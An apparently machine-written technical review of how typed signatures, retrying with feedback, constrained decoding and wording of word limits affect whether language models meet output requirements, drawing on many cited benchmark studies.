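| Requirement | Place in the signature | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate summary and rating | Two output fields | The parser |
| A rating from the risk register | Enumerated type | The parser |
| At most 50 words | Refinement type, repeated in the description | A word count |
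| No customer named | Instruction | A name search, given a list of customers |
| Refunds mentioned | Instruction | A reader, or roughly a keyword search |
| Suited to a finance director | Instruction | A person or a model judge |
| Correct cause and a fair rating | None | Someone who knows what happened |

A developer can partly express "suited to a finance director" as a type. A second signature could take the summary and return a true-or-false field, `suits_director`, and the program could reject any summary for which the field is false. The output would then have a type, but a model would still be judging whether the summary suits the director, with the error rates of any model judge.

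A correctly typed answer can still be wrong, as when a model rates a trivial outage "critical". A narrow type can even cause a wrong answer. A model that has to choose among four ratings can't reply that the report doesn't contain enough information, as it could in free text, unless the developer adds "unknown" to the list.

A list of permitted values can also make a model leave out correct content. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how much factual knowledge models write down under six different prompts, some of which included a fixed list of permitted relations. The structured prompts made the statements more accurate but much less complete. With one such prompt, GPT-5.4 reached its highest precision, 83.9%, but its recall was only 11.7%. Removing the list restored much of the recall and reduced precision only slightly. GPT-5.4 kept to the list 98 to 99% of the time, while DeepSeek V3.2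 did so 78% of the time with one list and 59% with another. Because a model may not keep to the list in its prompt, a program has to check the output to enforce it.

### Retrying with feedback

*DSPy Assertions* (2023) described a way to have a model correct answers that a program rejects. The developer wrote a command containing a true-or-false condition and an error message. If an answer failed the condition, DSPy ran the step again with the failed answer and the message added to the prompt. If the answers kept failing, one version of the command stopped the program, and another logged the problem and continued.

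DSPy has since replaced these commands with two modules, which DSPy's *Output Refinement* describes. `BestOfN` runs a task up to N times and returns the first answer whose score reaches a threshold. `Refine` also has a model write feedback after each failed attempt, based on the previous answer and the code of the scoring function, and passes that feedback to the next attempt. One example in the documentation scores summaries by their distance from 75 words:

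score = max(0, 1 − |words − 75| / 125)

With a threshold of 0.9, any summary between 63 and 87 words passes, and the program makes up to 50 attempts to get one. If none passes, `BestOfN` returns the highest-scoring answer, so a program with a strict limit has to check the length again.

How much retrying helps depends on why answers fail. If each attempt had an independent chance p of passing, the chance of at least one success in N attempts would be

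1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.7 and three attempts, this is 97.3%. But a model that misreads a requirement may misread it every time. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers asked eight small models to pick exactly two words from a list. If an answer broke the rules, the researchers told the model that its answer was invalid, restated the rules and let it try again. If that failed, they allowed up to five more attempts with random variation. Compliance started between 62.3% and 96.9%, and ended between 96.3% and 99.0% for seven of the models. Mistral 7B only rose from 81.8% to 86.8%. If its seven possible attempts had been independent, practically no failures would have remained, so its failures must have clustered on particular lists.

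The researchers didn't test whether restating the rules worked better than running the same prompt again. Retrying also improves only what the program checks, so a summary that passes on the fifth attempt has the right length but may no longer mention refunds.

### Other typed prompting systems

DSPy is one of several attempts to combine types with ordinary language. *Meaning Typed Prompting* (Irugalbandara, 2024) attaches explanations directly to the types, so an integer field named `yob` becomes `yob: int - Year of Birth`. The explanations are especially useful for units, which a number type alone leaves out. For example, a function that adds a temperature in Fahrenheit to one in Celsius can state the unit of each input and of the result. The paper also replaces JSON schemas with the shorter notation of Python classes and has the model repair answers that don't parse.

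Irugalbandara compared his library, Semantix, with six other frameworks on GPT-4o-mini. It had the best score for labelling commands (0.680, against 0.658 for OpenAI's structured outputs) and for finding names and other entities in text (0.842, against 0.837 for the runner-up), but came second at generating fictitious personal data. Each score is the geometric mean of reliability, task performance and token efficiency, so it doesn't measure compliance alone, and the framework that used the most tokens scored zero however good its answers were. He didn't compare Semantix with a plain-language prompt or with a version of Semantix without the explanations. His results show that a compact notation was competitive with other frameworks on one old model.

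Wu, Yang and Murali (2026), in *IMPROMPT*, object that DSPy makes developers choose between modules such as `Predict` and `ChainOfThought`, which are execution details unrelated to the task. In their language, Imprompt, a program specifies only the task, and the developer selects a compiler that decides how to run it. The command `reason` asks the model a question, `as` converts the answer to a type, `get` fills a gap in a template, and `say` produces output. A program for judging whether a use of copyrighted material is fair first queries the model about whether the work is highly transformative, converts the answer to true or false, and branches on the result. If the developer forgets the conversion, a type checker reports an error before the program calls a model.

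Every custom type in Imprompt consists of a description and one refinement, which is a rule about which strings are allowed. Even an integer is a string that matches a pattern of digits. A refinement works well for a severity rating, but Imprompt doesn't support records, so no single type can describe an answer that contains a summary and a rating with separate conditions. Imprompt also can't express requirements of meaning or style. Wu and colleagues give the example of text in a Shakespearean style, and "suited to a finance director" would fail for the same reason. Their type checker is also permissive enough to let a developer convert the answer to "What day of the week is it today?" into true or false.

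Imprompt has two compilers. One turns the whole program into a single prompt, and the other makes a series of smaller calls in the order the program specifies. Both use constrained decoding to enforce the types.

### Evidence on whether typing raises compliance

A controlled experiment would state the same requirements in prose and as types, give both versions to the same model with the same enforcement, and count how many requirements each version's answers met. Researchers don't seem to have done this for current models. Many reports of DSPy's success don't isolate the effect of signatures, because they combine them with prompt optimisers. *Optimizing LLM Prompt Engineering with DSPy Based Declarative Learning* (2026), for instance, attributes DSPy's advantage over manual prompts to its systematic search for better prompts.

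Wu and colleagues came closest, with three small models. On five labelling and text-conversion tasks with 67 tests in all, they compared the original plain-language prompt with typed versions, including one that kept the typed prompt but switched off the enforcement. Averaged over all 67 tests, the results for the two larger models were:

| Version of the task | Phi 3.5 Mini | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
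| Plain-language prompt | 39% | 75% |
| Typed, one prompt, not enforced | 40% | 39% |
| Typed, one prompt, enforced | 34% | 45% |
| Typed, step by step, enforced | 79% | 70% |

Typed notation by itself made almost no difference to Phi's performance and made Gemma's much worse. Enforcement helped Gemma slightly and hurt Phi. Running the program in steps produced the only large gain, and only for Phi. On a task that involved adding HTML tags to paragraphs, Phi succeeded 94.4% of the time with the stepwise version. Gemma succeeded 27.8% of the time with that version, compared with 77.8% with a plain-language prompt. The typed prompts also had a different layout, with XML-style tags, which may account for part of the harm.

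On 276 yes-or-no questions about tax law, the stepwise version did best on all three models, with 51.4 to 59.4% correct, compared with 48.6 to 56.2% for plain language. Random guessing would score about 50%. In the single-prompt version, accuracy fell sharply when Wu and colleagues removed the enforcement. These results support checking and splitting up a task more than typed notation. Models this small may also read an unfamiliar notation worse than current models.

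For larger models, there is good evidence on the narrower question of whether it matters if an instruction is in the prompt or the schema. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, began looking into this after a model kept assigning short keywords to a category meant for full questions. Rewriting the definition in the schema did not help, but moving the same text to the system prompt improved the results at once. To test this, she asked models to sort 48 workplace messages into four categories with invented names such as "tomil" and "varek", so that the definitions were the only clue. She kept the output schema the same and moved only the definitions.

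Across ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, putting the definitions in the schema never scored more than about a point higher than putting them in the system prompt. GPT-4.1 scored 77.1% with the definitions in the schema and 89.6% with them in the system prompt, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 80.0% and 91.3%. Placement made little or no difference for the other configurations. The test was small, so GPT-4.1's gap of 12.5 points amounts to six messages. DSPy's default adapter avoids the problem because it writes field descriptions into the system prompt.

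The position of a long list of rules can also matter. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested prompts with up to 160 rules and found that moving the list helped two models, hurt two and had no effect on a fifth. According to the paper, developers make such choices with "almost no controlled evidence".

Lin then gave models correct definitions in the system prompt and swapped definitions in the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was mostly following the schema. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 73.3%, while GPT-4.1 lost only 2.9 points. Schema descriptions can therefore change a model's answers, and a limit given as 50 in one place and 40 in another may cause errors.

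Even the name of a field can act as an instruction. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) gave seven small open models school maths problems and had them answer in JSON with a field for their working. Changing the field's name from `steps` to a full sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step raised accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 60.5% to 48.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. When Le also put the sentence in the prompt, the Llama model reached 68.5%. A developer who picks a field name to keep the code tidy may be changing the results, and DSPy's optimisers won't correct the choice.

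The most consistent gain in Lin's experiment came from requiring the model to fill in a free-text reasoning field before the label, which is essentially what DSPy's `ChainOfThought` does. With the definitions still in the schema, this raised GPT-5.4 from 80.0% to 100% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 53.8% to 77.5%. GPT-5.4 also reached 100% without the field when its own reasoning was switched on, so the field may add nothing for some reasoning models. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17.5 points from the field even with reasoning on.

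## Forcing an answer to fit a schema

A validator can reject a severity rating of "7 out of 10" only after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing it by blocking every token that would break a grammar or schema. OpenAI and other providers offer it as a setting, and developers who run their own models can add it with a library. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether controlling the form of an answer this way makes its content worse.

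### Masking one token at a time

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, write the method as a short loop. Before the model starts, software compiles the schema into a grammar or an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. One state might be "inside the severity field, nothing written yet". The software and the model then repeat these steps:

1. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer from the current state.
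2. The model computes a probability for every token, as it always does.
3. The software sets the probability of all illegal tokens to zero. This step is known as masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the answer and moves to the next state.

The end token becomes legal only when the answer is complete. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all legal tokens, then a legal token's new probability is

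q(t) = p(t) / Z

Suppose the model has written `"severity": "` and is about to choose the rating. With invented but plausible numbers, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `7` | 0.35 | 0 |
| `high` | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| `critical` | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| `severe` | 0.10 | 0 |
| `medium` | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| `low` | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0 |

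The four permitted ratings have a total probability of 0.50, so masking doubles the probability of each. If the software picks `high`, the only legal next token is the closing quotation mark. The manager's program then receives a valid rating, with no sign that half the original probability was on other tokens.

Tokens rarely match the words in a schema exactly. A model may write "critical" as `crit` followed by `ical`, so the software has to allow `crit` and keep track of which letters are still missing. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a way to speed this up by comparing in advance the model's vocabulary with the grammar's symbols.

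This bookkeeping used to be slow, and with some libraries it still is. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that the library XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average and 19.5 seconds in the worst case. In the tests in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing JSON slowed generation itself by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. Masking can also save time, because where only one continuation is legal, as with a field name, the software can insert it without running the model. The library Guidance does this. Geng and colleagues measured it at 6.4 milliseconds per token on schemas for function calls, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints.

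### Masking compared with retrying

A developer could also run the model repeatedly and throw away invalid answers, which is called rejection sampling. Both methods produce only valid answers, but with different probabilities.

Suppose `high` has a probability of 0.6 and `critical` 0.4. Without constraints, the model would close the quotation mark straight after `high` only 10% of the time. Otherwise it would continue with something illegal, such as "high for EU customers". After `critical`, it would close the quotation mark 90% of the time. Masking only considers whether a token can lead to a valid answer. Both can, so `high` keeps its 0.6, and the software then forces the closing mark. Under rejection sampling, a valid `high` turns up in 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 of attempts and a valid `critical` in 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Among the valid answers, the share of `high` is

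0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36) = 0.14

Rejection sampling thus gives the model's own distribution, conditioned on the whole answer being valid, and here takes about 2.4 attempts per answer. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that step-by-step masking samples from a different distribution.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate the gap with strings of five binary digits. Their grammar allows 17 strings, made up of the 16 that start with 1 and 00000. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every digit, 00000 should come up once in 17 times. With masking it comes up half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the rest to be 0.

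To correct this, the software would have to multiply each legal token's probability by the chance that the model would then produce a valid output without constraints. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance expected future grammaticality. Nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic grammar, but Özgü and colleagues trained a small program to estimate it from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. Averaged across grammars, their best versions brought the distribution four to five times closer to the conditional one than plain masking did, measured by KL divergence. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, whereas a method based on repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long.

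A distribution closer to the model's own isn't necessarily closer to the right rating. If the model tends to write "high for EU customers", the 0.6 may be a fair estimate of how severe the outage was, and rejection sampling discards it because the model tends to add qualifications. Masking does more damage when the blocked text was part of the value. Geng and colleagues imagine a model that is about to write 89,000 in a field that allows only digits. The software blocks the comma after 89, and the model, now partway through a number it would never have written without a comma, produces 890000 instead of 89000.

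Early choices that masking cannot undo seem to reduce accuracy. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports tests with beam search, which keeps several partial answers going and can drop one that turns out badly. On a task of finding names in text, beam search raised the score of a grammar-constrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.752 to 0.857. Beam search can also help without a grammar, so not all of that gain comes from repairing the effects of masking.

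### Gaps in the guarantee

Constrained decoding guarantees a valid answer only if the software enforces every rule in the schema. Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 schemas from real projects and used them to test six systems: Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar, Llama.cpp, and the services of OpenAI and Google. On schemas for function calls, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave valid output 90% of the time without constrained decoding and 96% with Guidance. On GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the rates were 13% and 41%. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of these large schemas, but every output it gave for them was valid.

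Google's service supported fewer than 1% of the schemas. The four open-source systems accepted more schemas than either service but enforced them less reliably. Software is under-constrained if it allows answers the schema forbids, and over-constrained if it blocks answers the schema allows. In a standard test suite with 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar was under-constrained in 38 categories and Guidance in one. The project that develops Guidance also publishes the benchmark, and all of these systems have had nearly two years of updates since. A developer should still run an ordinary validator on the finished answer. It will also catch an answer that reached the length limit before its closing bracket, which is invalid even though every token was legal.

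Over-constrained software is harder to notice, because the output always passes the validator.

### Whether masking makes answers worse

The argument began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a strict format than when they wrote freely. The tasks included joining the last letters of several names, tracking objects that people swap, and solving school maths problems from GSM8K. Will Kurt, who works for .txt, the company behind Outlines, disputed the comparison between JSON and natural language. According to Geng and colleagues, Kurt blamed poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas in his reply, *Say What You Mean*.

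Comparing free text with enforced JSON changes several things at once. The prompt asks for something different, the model has to reason inside a JSON field or not at all, and the software masks tokens. Later researchers tried to change only the masking. Geng and colleagues used Kurt's prompts and a JSON format with a reasoning field before the answer. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested free text, then a prompt requesting a format, then the same prompt with masking. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes the same three stages on other models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (October 2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, matched the conditions most closely. In one experiment, they reused the same reasoning text and masked only the final answer.

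The table compares accuracy when the prompt merely requested the format with accuracy when software enforced it.

| Source and test | Kept the same | Requested | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Prompt and format | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, average of six open models | Prompt and format | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3 8B on GSM8K | Task, seeds and schema | 95.1% | 93.9% |
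| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Task, seeds and schema | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Ray, three models under 2 billion parameters | Models and problems | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Ray, Qwen2.5 1.5B making calendar entries | Model and required fields | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, six Qwen models on last letters | Prompt, format and reasoning text | 57.5–86.8% | 60.4–89.9% |

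Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot hurt under certain conditions. The reasoning text must stay the same, and the schema must permit the correct answer. The chance of producing the correct answer with masking is then

P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where P(correct) is the chance without masking and each Z is the total probability of the legal tokens at one step. No Z can exceed 1, so the division can only leave the chance as it was or raise it. In the first severity example, Z was 0.50 at the step that chose the rating, and masking raised `high` from 0.30 to 0.60.

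This is compatible with Özgü and colleagues' objection, because the two groups compare masking with different things. In the second severity example, an unconstrained attempt gives a valid `critical` 36% of the time, and masking raises that to 40%. Rejection sampling would give it 86% of the time. If `critical` is the right rating, masking is slightly more accurate than a single unconstrained attempt but much less accurate than retrying until the output is valid.

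The evidence also depends on how researchers score a correct answer in the wrong format. Nguyen and colleagues count it as wrong if a program cannot extract it, so masking raises the score when it puts such an answer in the right format. Lee and colleagues searched the text for the answer when the JSON did not parse, so fixing the format could raise the score less. Ray scored his small models both ways. Masking lowered their scores by 8.7 points when he counted every correct answer, but by only 1.0 point when he counted only the correct answers a program could use, because many correct answers without masking were in malformed JSON. The second figure is the relevant one for a developer whose program crashes on malformed JSON.

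Scoring can't explain why the model did worse with masking in Ray's calendar test, because its output was 100% valid with or without it. The model had to turn a request for a meeting into a calendar entry. When the request was for 30 minutes with Leo, the constrained model entered the right date, time, person and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. Of the 104 failures with masking, 102 had only the duration wrong. If the software had blocked only tokens that lead to invalid answers, the proof implies that the model would have done at least as well as it did without masking. So either the software also blocked some valid answers, perhaps by requiring particular spacing or an order of fields that the validator didn't, or the prompt, sampling or serving software differed too.

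The 25-point loss for Llama 3.1 8B also seems to come from a specific set-up. When Geng and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark, masking raised its score by between 1.5 and 3.7 points, so the cause of the loss is probably the prompt, the schema, the scoring or the software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes how easily such errors arise. In an early run, Qwen3 8B scored only 27.2% in free text, compared with its usual 92% or so, because someone had left its reasoning mode on and it ran out of tokens before answering.

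In the two best-matched comparisons, masking lowers scores by a point or two when the scoring doesn't penalize bad formatting and raises them by a few points when it does. Large losses still occur in practice, and a developer can find them by running the same prompt with and without enforcement.

Masking helps most when the schema contains information about the answer. For the last-letter task with four names, Nguyen and colleagues restricted the answer to exactly four letters, and restrictions of this kind raised scores by up to 17.4 points. A list of permitted ratings helps in the same way, provided it includes the right one.

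### Room to reason before the answer

Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format lowered accuracy more than enforcing it did. Across the six open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format through masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy from the request and mostly gained on logic puzzles. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models generally did better when they reasoned in ordinary text than inside JSON, though Qwen3 8B was an exception.

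The order of fields in a schema matters. If `severity` comes before the explanation, the model has to choose the rating before it has written anything about the outage, and the explanation can no longer change it. Putting the explanation first lets the model work out the rating before recording it. The manager's signature does put the summary before the rating, but a 50-word summary for a finance director leaves little room to assess how bad the outage was.

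Ray compared these arrangements on four small models. They got 26.8% right with a schema for the answer alone, 36.5% when the schema also had a field for a short rationale, and 40.7% when they could reason in free text before formatting the answer. He used only 20 examples per type of task, so the exact differences are uncertain. For the larger open models, Lee and colleagues found that the format did harm mainly when it made answers much shorter or much longer than they would otherwise have been. The formatted answer was shorter than the same model's free-text answer in 71% of cases.

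Even a schema with a reasoning field can fail if the model writes nothing useful in that field. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML on GPT-5.4 nano, its accuracy on competition maths fell by 59.4 points. The model often wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. Enforcing JSON instead raised accuracy by 2.2 points. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the model to produce structured output in JSON and that the training did not carry over to other formats.

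Developers can also keep the reasoning out of the schema. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely in one call and convert the answer to the required format in a second. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Switching on a model's built-in reasoning improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11. It did not help with writing quality, and models that had to produce LaTeX, a markup language for documents, still wrote worse prose.

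Nguyen and colleagues tested a method with less overhead. The model writes freely until it produces its end token, then the software starts masking and has the model write the answer as JSON. This added fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

With a reasoning model, a developer has to apply the mask only to the final answer. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) describes two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Enforcing a schema on the whole response forced the reasoning into it too, so the researchers added a condition in which the models reasoned freely first.

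Requiring a schema doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the schema leaves enough room for reasoning. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system for logic problems that has the model return a large JSON object, in which every goal, derivation and verdict starts with a free-text reasoning field. The system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Only 34 of 4,085 responses needed repair.

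### Valid answers with wrong values

Ray's calendar schema required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1. Both 30 and 180 meet that requirement, and no schema written before the request arrives can specify which one the user wants.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured the gap between validity and correctness. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with a reference answer that people had written and checked. The texts were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents already converted to text, and meeting transcripts. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 99.3% of the time. No model got more than 80.4% of the values right. On the Wikipedia passages, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's answers were valid, but fewer than half were correct in every field.

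In one transcript, a team discussed a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model recorded the target age as "25 to 35". A validator can't detect this error, and neither can a reader who hasn't seen the transcript. In free text, the model might have hedged or quoted the speaker, but a field holds only the value.

The scoring is strict enough to reject "United States" when the reference says "American", or a correct list in a different order. The researchers also switched off reasoning wherever they could, so the accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do with reasoning on. Strict scoring is less likely to explain why the best results were 83.0% on Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The researchers work for a company whose own model is among the 21.

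In the main test, the schema was only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues also tested three models on the meeting transcripts with the models' providers enforcing the schema. With enforcement, Gemini 2.5 Flash's valid answers rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and its correct values rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. The benchmark gives no credit for values in an invalid answer, so having more valid answers was bound to raise the share of correct values somewhat. Among valid answers, accuracy hardly changed, from about 27.6% to 28.2%, calculated by dividing correct values by valid answers. GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid answers with enforcement (80.8%) than without it (86.9%).

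Chavan's tests on five small models show which errors masking repairs. Two of the models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Masking forced them to write numbers, which were correct, and their accuracy on that task rose from 0 to 100%. Another task called for a web search followed by an email. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, requested only the search, and masking did not help because a single action still fit the schema. Llama 3.2 1B produced both actions under one of the two libraries and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

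Programs that act on a model's output should also check it against the rules of the business. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take customers' orders, with the schema either requested or enforced. Enforcement had no clear effect on how often the largest model interpreted the order correctly (83.0% without it, 81.3% with it). For Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the share of orders that the system wrongly accepted from 13.3% to 8.3%, which is still too many to process unchecked. The paper recommends that separate code make this check before any valid output triggers a transaction. In the manager's case, such code could hold back any report rated "low" that mentions a refund.

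## Why models miss length limits and what helps

Models often break the manager's 50-word limit, even though a program can check it with one line of code. Software could block everything after the fiftieth word, much as constrained decoding blocks an illegal rating, but the summary might then stop mid-sentence. To avoid this, the model itself has to finish the summary within the limit.

### Why stopping on time is hard

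The manager counts words, but the model writes tokens, about 67 for 50 words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. The model also has no built-in word counter. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, trace the problem to the architecture, which has no component for adding up. Unless the model writes a running total into its output, it can only estimate how much it has written.

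Xie and Lee asked eleven models to count the tokens in sentences of one to ten words. Average accuracy was at least 95% for sentences of one or two words and below 20% for sentences of ten. They asked for tokens but scored the answers against word counts, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct token counts.

An accurate count would solve only part of the problem. To finish a 50-word summary properly, the model has to cover the refunds by around word 40 and then start its last sentence. Longer texts need more planning. If a 3,000-word brief has twelve sections and the model spends 2,800 words on the first eight, it can't go back and cut them unless it has drafted the whole brief in its reasoning first.

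### Measuring a miss

The manager's limit is a maximum. Other requests set a minimum ("at least 300 words"), a range ("40 to 50 words") or an exact count. Researchers usually measure a miss by its relative deviation:

d = (actual length − target length) / target length

If the target is 50 words, a 62-word summary is 12/50, or 24%, over, and a 38-word summary is 24% under. These deviations average to zero, so a model that misses badly in both directions can look perfect unless the researcher averages the absolute values. Only positive deviations break a maximum and only negative ones break a minimum, but any deviation breaks an exact count.

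A word limit also needs a definition of "word". Zhan and colleagues split the text at spaces. In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) print a summary that they count as exactly 20 words. Splitting at spaces gives 19, and the count reaches 20 only if "Amazon's" counts as two. *Length Value Model* (2026) sets its limits in tokens, because tokens determine how much computation an answer takes, and warns that its scores aren't comparable with word-based scores.

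### How far models miss

The broadest test is LIFEBench, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, ran on 26 models. They took 360 tasks in English and Chinese, such as answering a question or summarising a long text, and combined each with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese) and three kinds of limit. For exact counts, they turned the deviation into a score out of 100:

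- score = 100 × e^(5d) if the text is too short
- score = 100 × e^(−2d) if it is too long

The 62-word summary would score 62 and the 38-word summary 30. The researchers penalize excess length less than shortfall because a reader can delete the excess. The manager would rate the shorter summary higher, since only the longer one breaks the limit.

On exact counts, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, came first with 75.4 and missed by 13% on average, while GPT-4o missed by 31%. The top three were all reasoning models, but reasoning didn't always help. DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.7, lower than the 54.3 scored by DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering.

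Scores dropped sharply as the target lengths grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 81 at 256 words to 37 at 2,048 words, and no model stayed above 40 at 4,096 words and beyond. Zhang and colleagues read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and found that it drafted an answer, counted the words and revised. This partly worked for short targets and failed for long ones. At 8,192 words, models also stopped early or refused the task in more than 10% of cases on average.

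Maximum lengths looked much easier to follow, with 19 models scoring above 90. But any answer of ordinary length satisfies a maximum of 4,096 or 8,192 words, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can control the length of its answers.

Newer models still differ widely in how well they keep to a long maximum when staying under it takes effort. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), twenty models wrote military planning briefs, each from a packet of ten to twelve documents. The prompt included a list of twelve topics, an instruction to be thorough and a maximum of 3,000 words. Seven models never exceeded the maximum, but across all twenty, 289 of 660 briefs (44%) did.

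| Model | Briefs over 3,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 2,034 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 of 30 | 3,034 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 |

More reasoning made little difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded the limit in every brief at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and wrote the most at high effort. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded it, even at low effort, where it used about 24 reasoning tokens. That is too few to draft a 2,300-word brief and count its words, so the model must keep its answers short some other way.

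Astra's longest brief at medium effort had 2,504 words, about 500 below the limit. Without the limit, it wrote 7,084 words on average, and its content score rose from 0.485 to 0.562. A model that stays well below a maximum may leave out something the reader wanted.

### Whether models can estimate their own length

*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poor estimates of length go together with poor control of it. Three small models wrote 1,000 summaries of government reports, with targets between 100 and 400 tokens. The researchers then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked how long it was. Errors in estimating length and in meeting the target both grew with the length of the text. Llama 3.1 8B estimated word counts much more accurately than token counts, and it also met word targets more closely, missing by an average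 of 33 words compared with 109 tokens.

That finding is a correlation in three small models, and estimating the length of a finished text differs from keeping track of length while writing. The same researchers found stronger evidence when they tried supplying the missing count during generation, which improved length control in most of their tests.

The word count a model gives for its own text can also be biased towards the number in the request. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to add a word count to their answers, GLM-4-9B gave counts that matched the instruction even when its text did not. Counting the words is therefore more reliable than asking the model "Is this under 50 words?"

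Yet researchers have found accurate information about length inside models. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of several open models while the models shortened single sentences. They trained a small network to estimate from this activity how many tokens the model had written so far. The network explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the token count when it used the attention outputs of the second layer of Llama 2 7B.

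The researchers then looked for individual units that carried this information and multiplied their activity by negative or positive factors. Negative factors made the summaries longer. Positive factors made them shorter only when the prompt gave detailed length information, including how many tokens to keep and how many to delete. Changing the units least related to length had no significant effect.

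These results are compatible with models counting words badly. The summaries were at most a sentence long, the network predicted tokens rather than words, and explaining 99% of the variation still allows small errors that would break an exact limit. A model can have a good internal signal for roughly how far along it is and still be unable to convert that into an exact position, such as word 47 of 50. The finding is also little practical help to the manager, because changing a model's internal activity requires access to its weights.

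### How to word the limit

Wording makes some difference. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model make small edits to ordinary questions, such as "How to cook an omelette?", to make the answer obey a word limit. An edit succeeded if the answer had fewer than 50 words, a threshold the editing model didn't know. Another step summarised which kinds of edit worked on each target model.

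For GPT-5, these edits worked:

- stating a low number of words, such as 50 or fewer
- limiting the response to a single paragraph
- attaching the number to the output, as in "Set the length of the summary to X words"

Asking for a "brief" or "concise" answer without giving a number was unreliable, as were limits in characters or sentences. Minimums and limits of 100 or 200 words also failed, but the test would have counted them as failures even if the model had obeyed them. For example, a 90-word answer obeys a 100-word limit but would still have failed. The experiment supports using a low explicit number over a vague adjective, but provides almost no evidence on whether GPT-5 obeys high limits or minimums.

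Kalibhat and colleagues checked the summary by using it to guide edits to 100 new questions. With up to four edits, GPT-5's success rate rose from 33% to 86%, and GPT-4o's rose from 30% to 49%.

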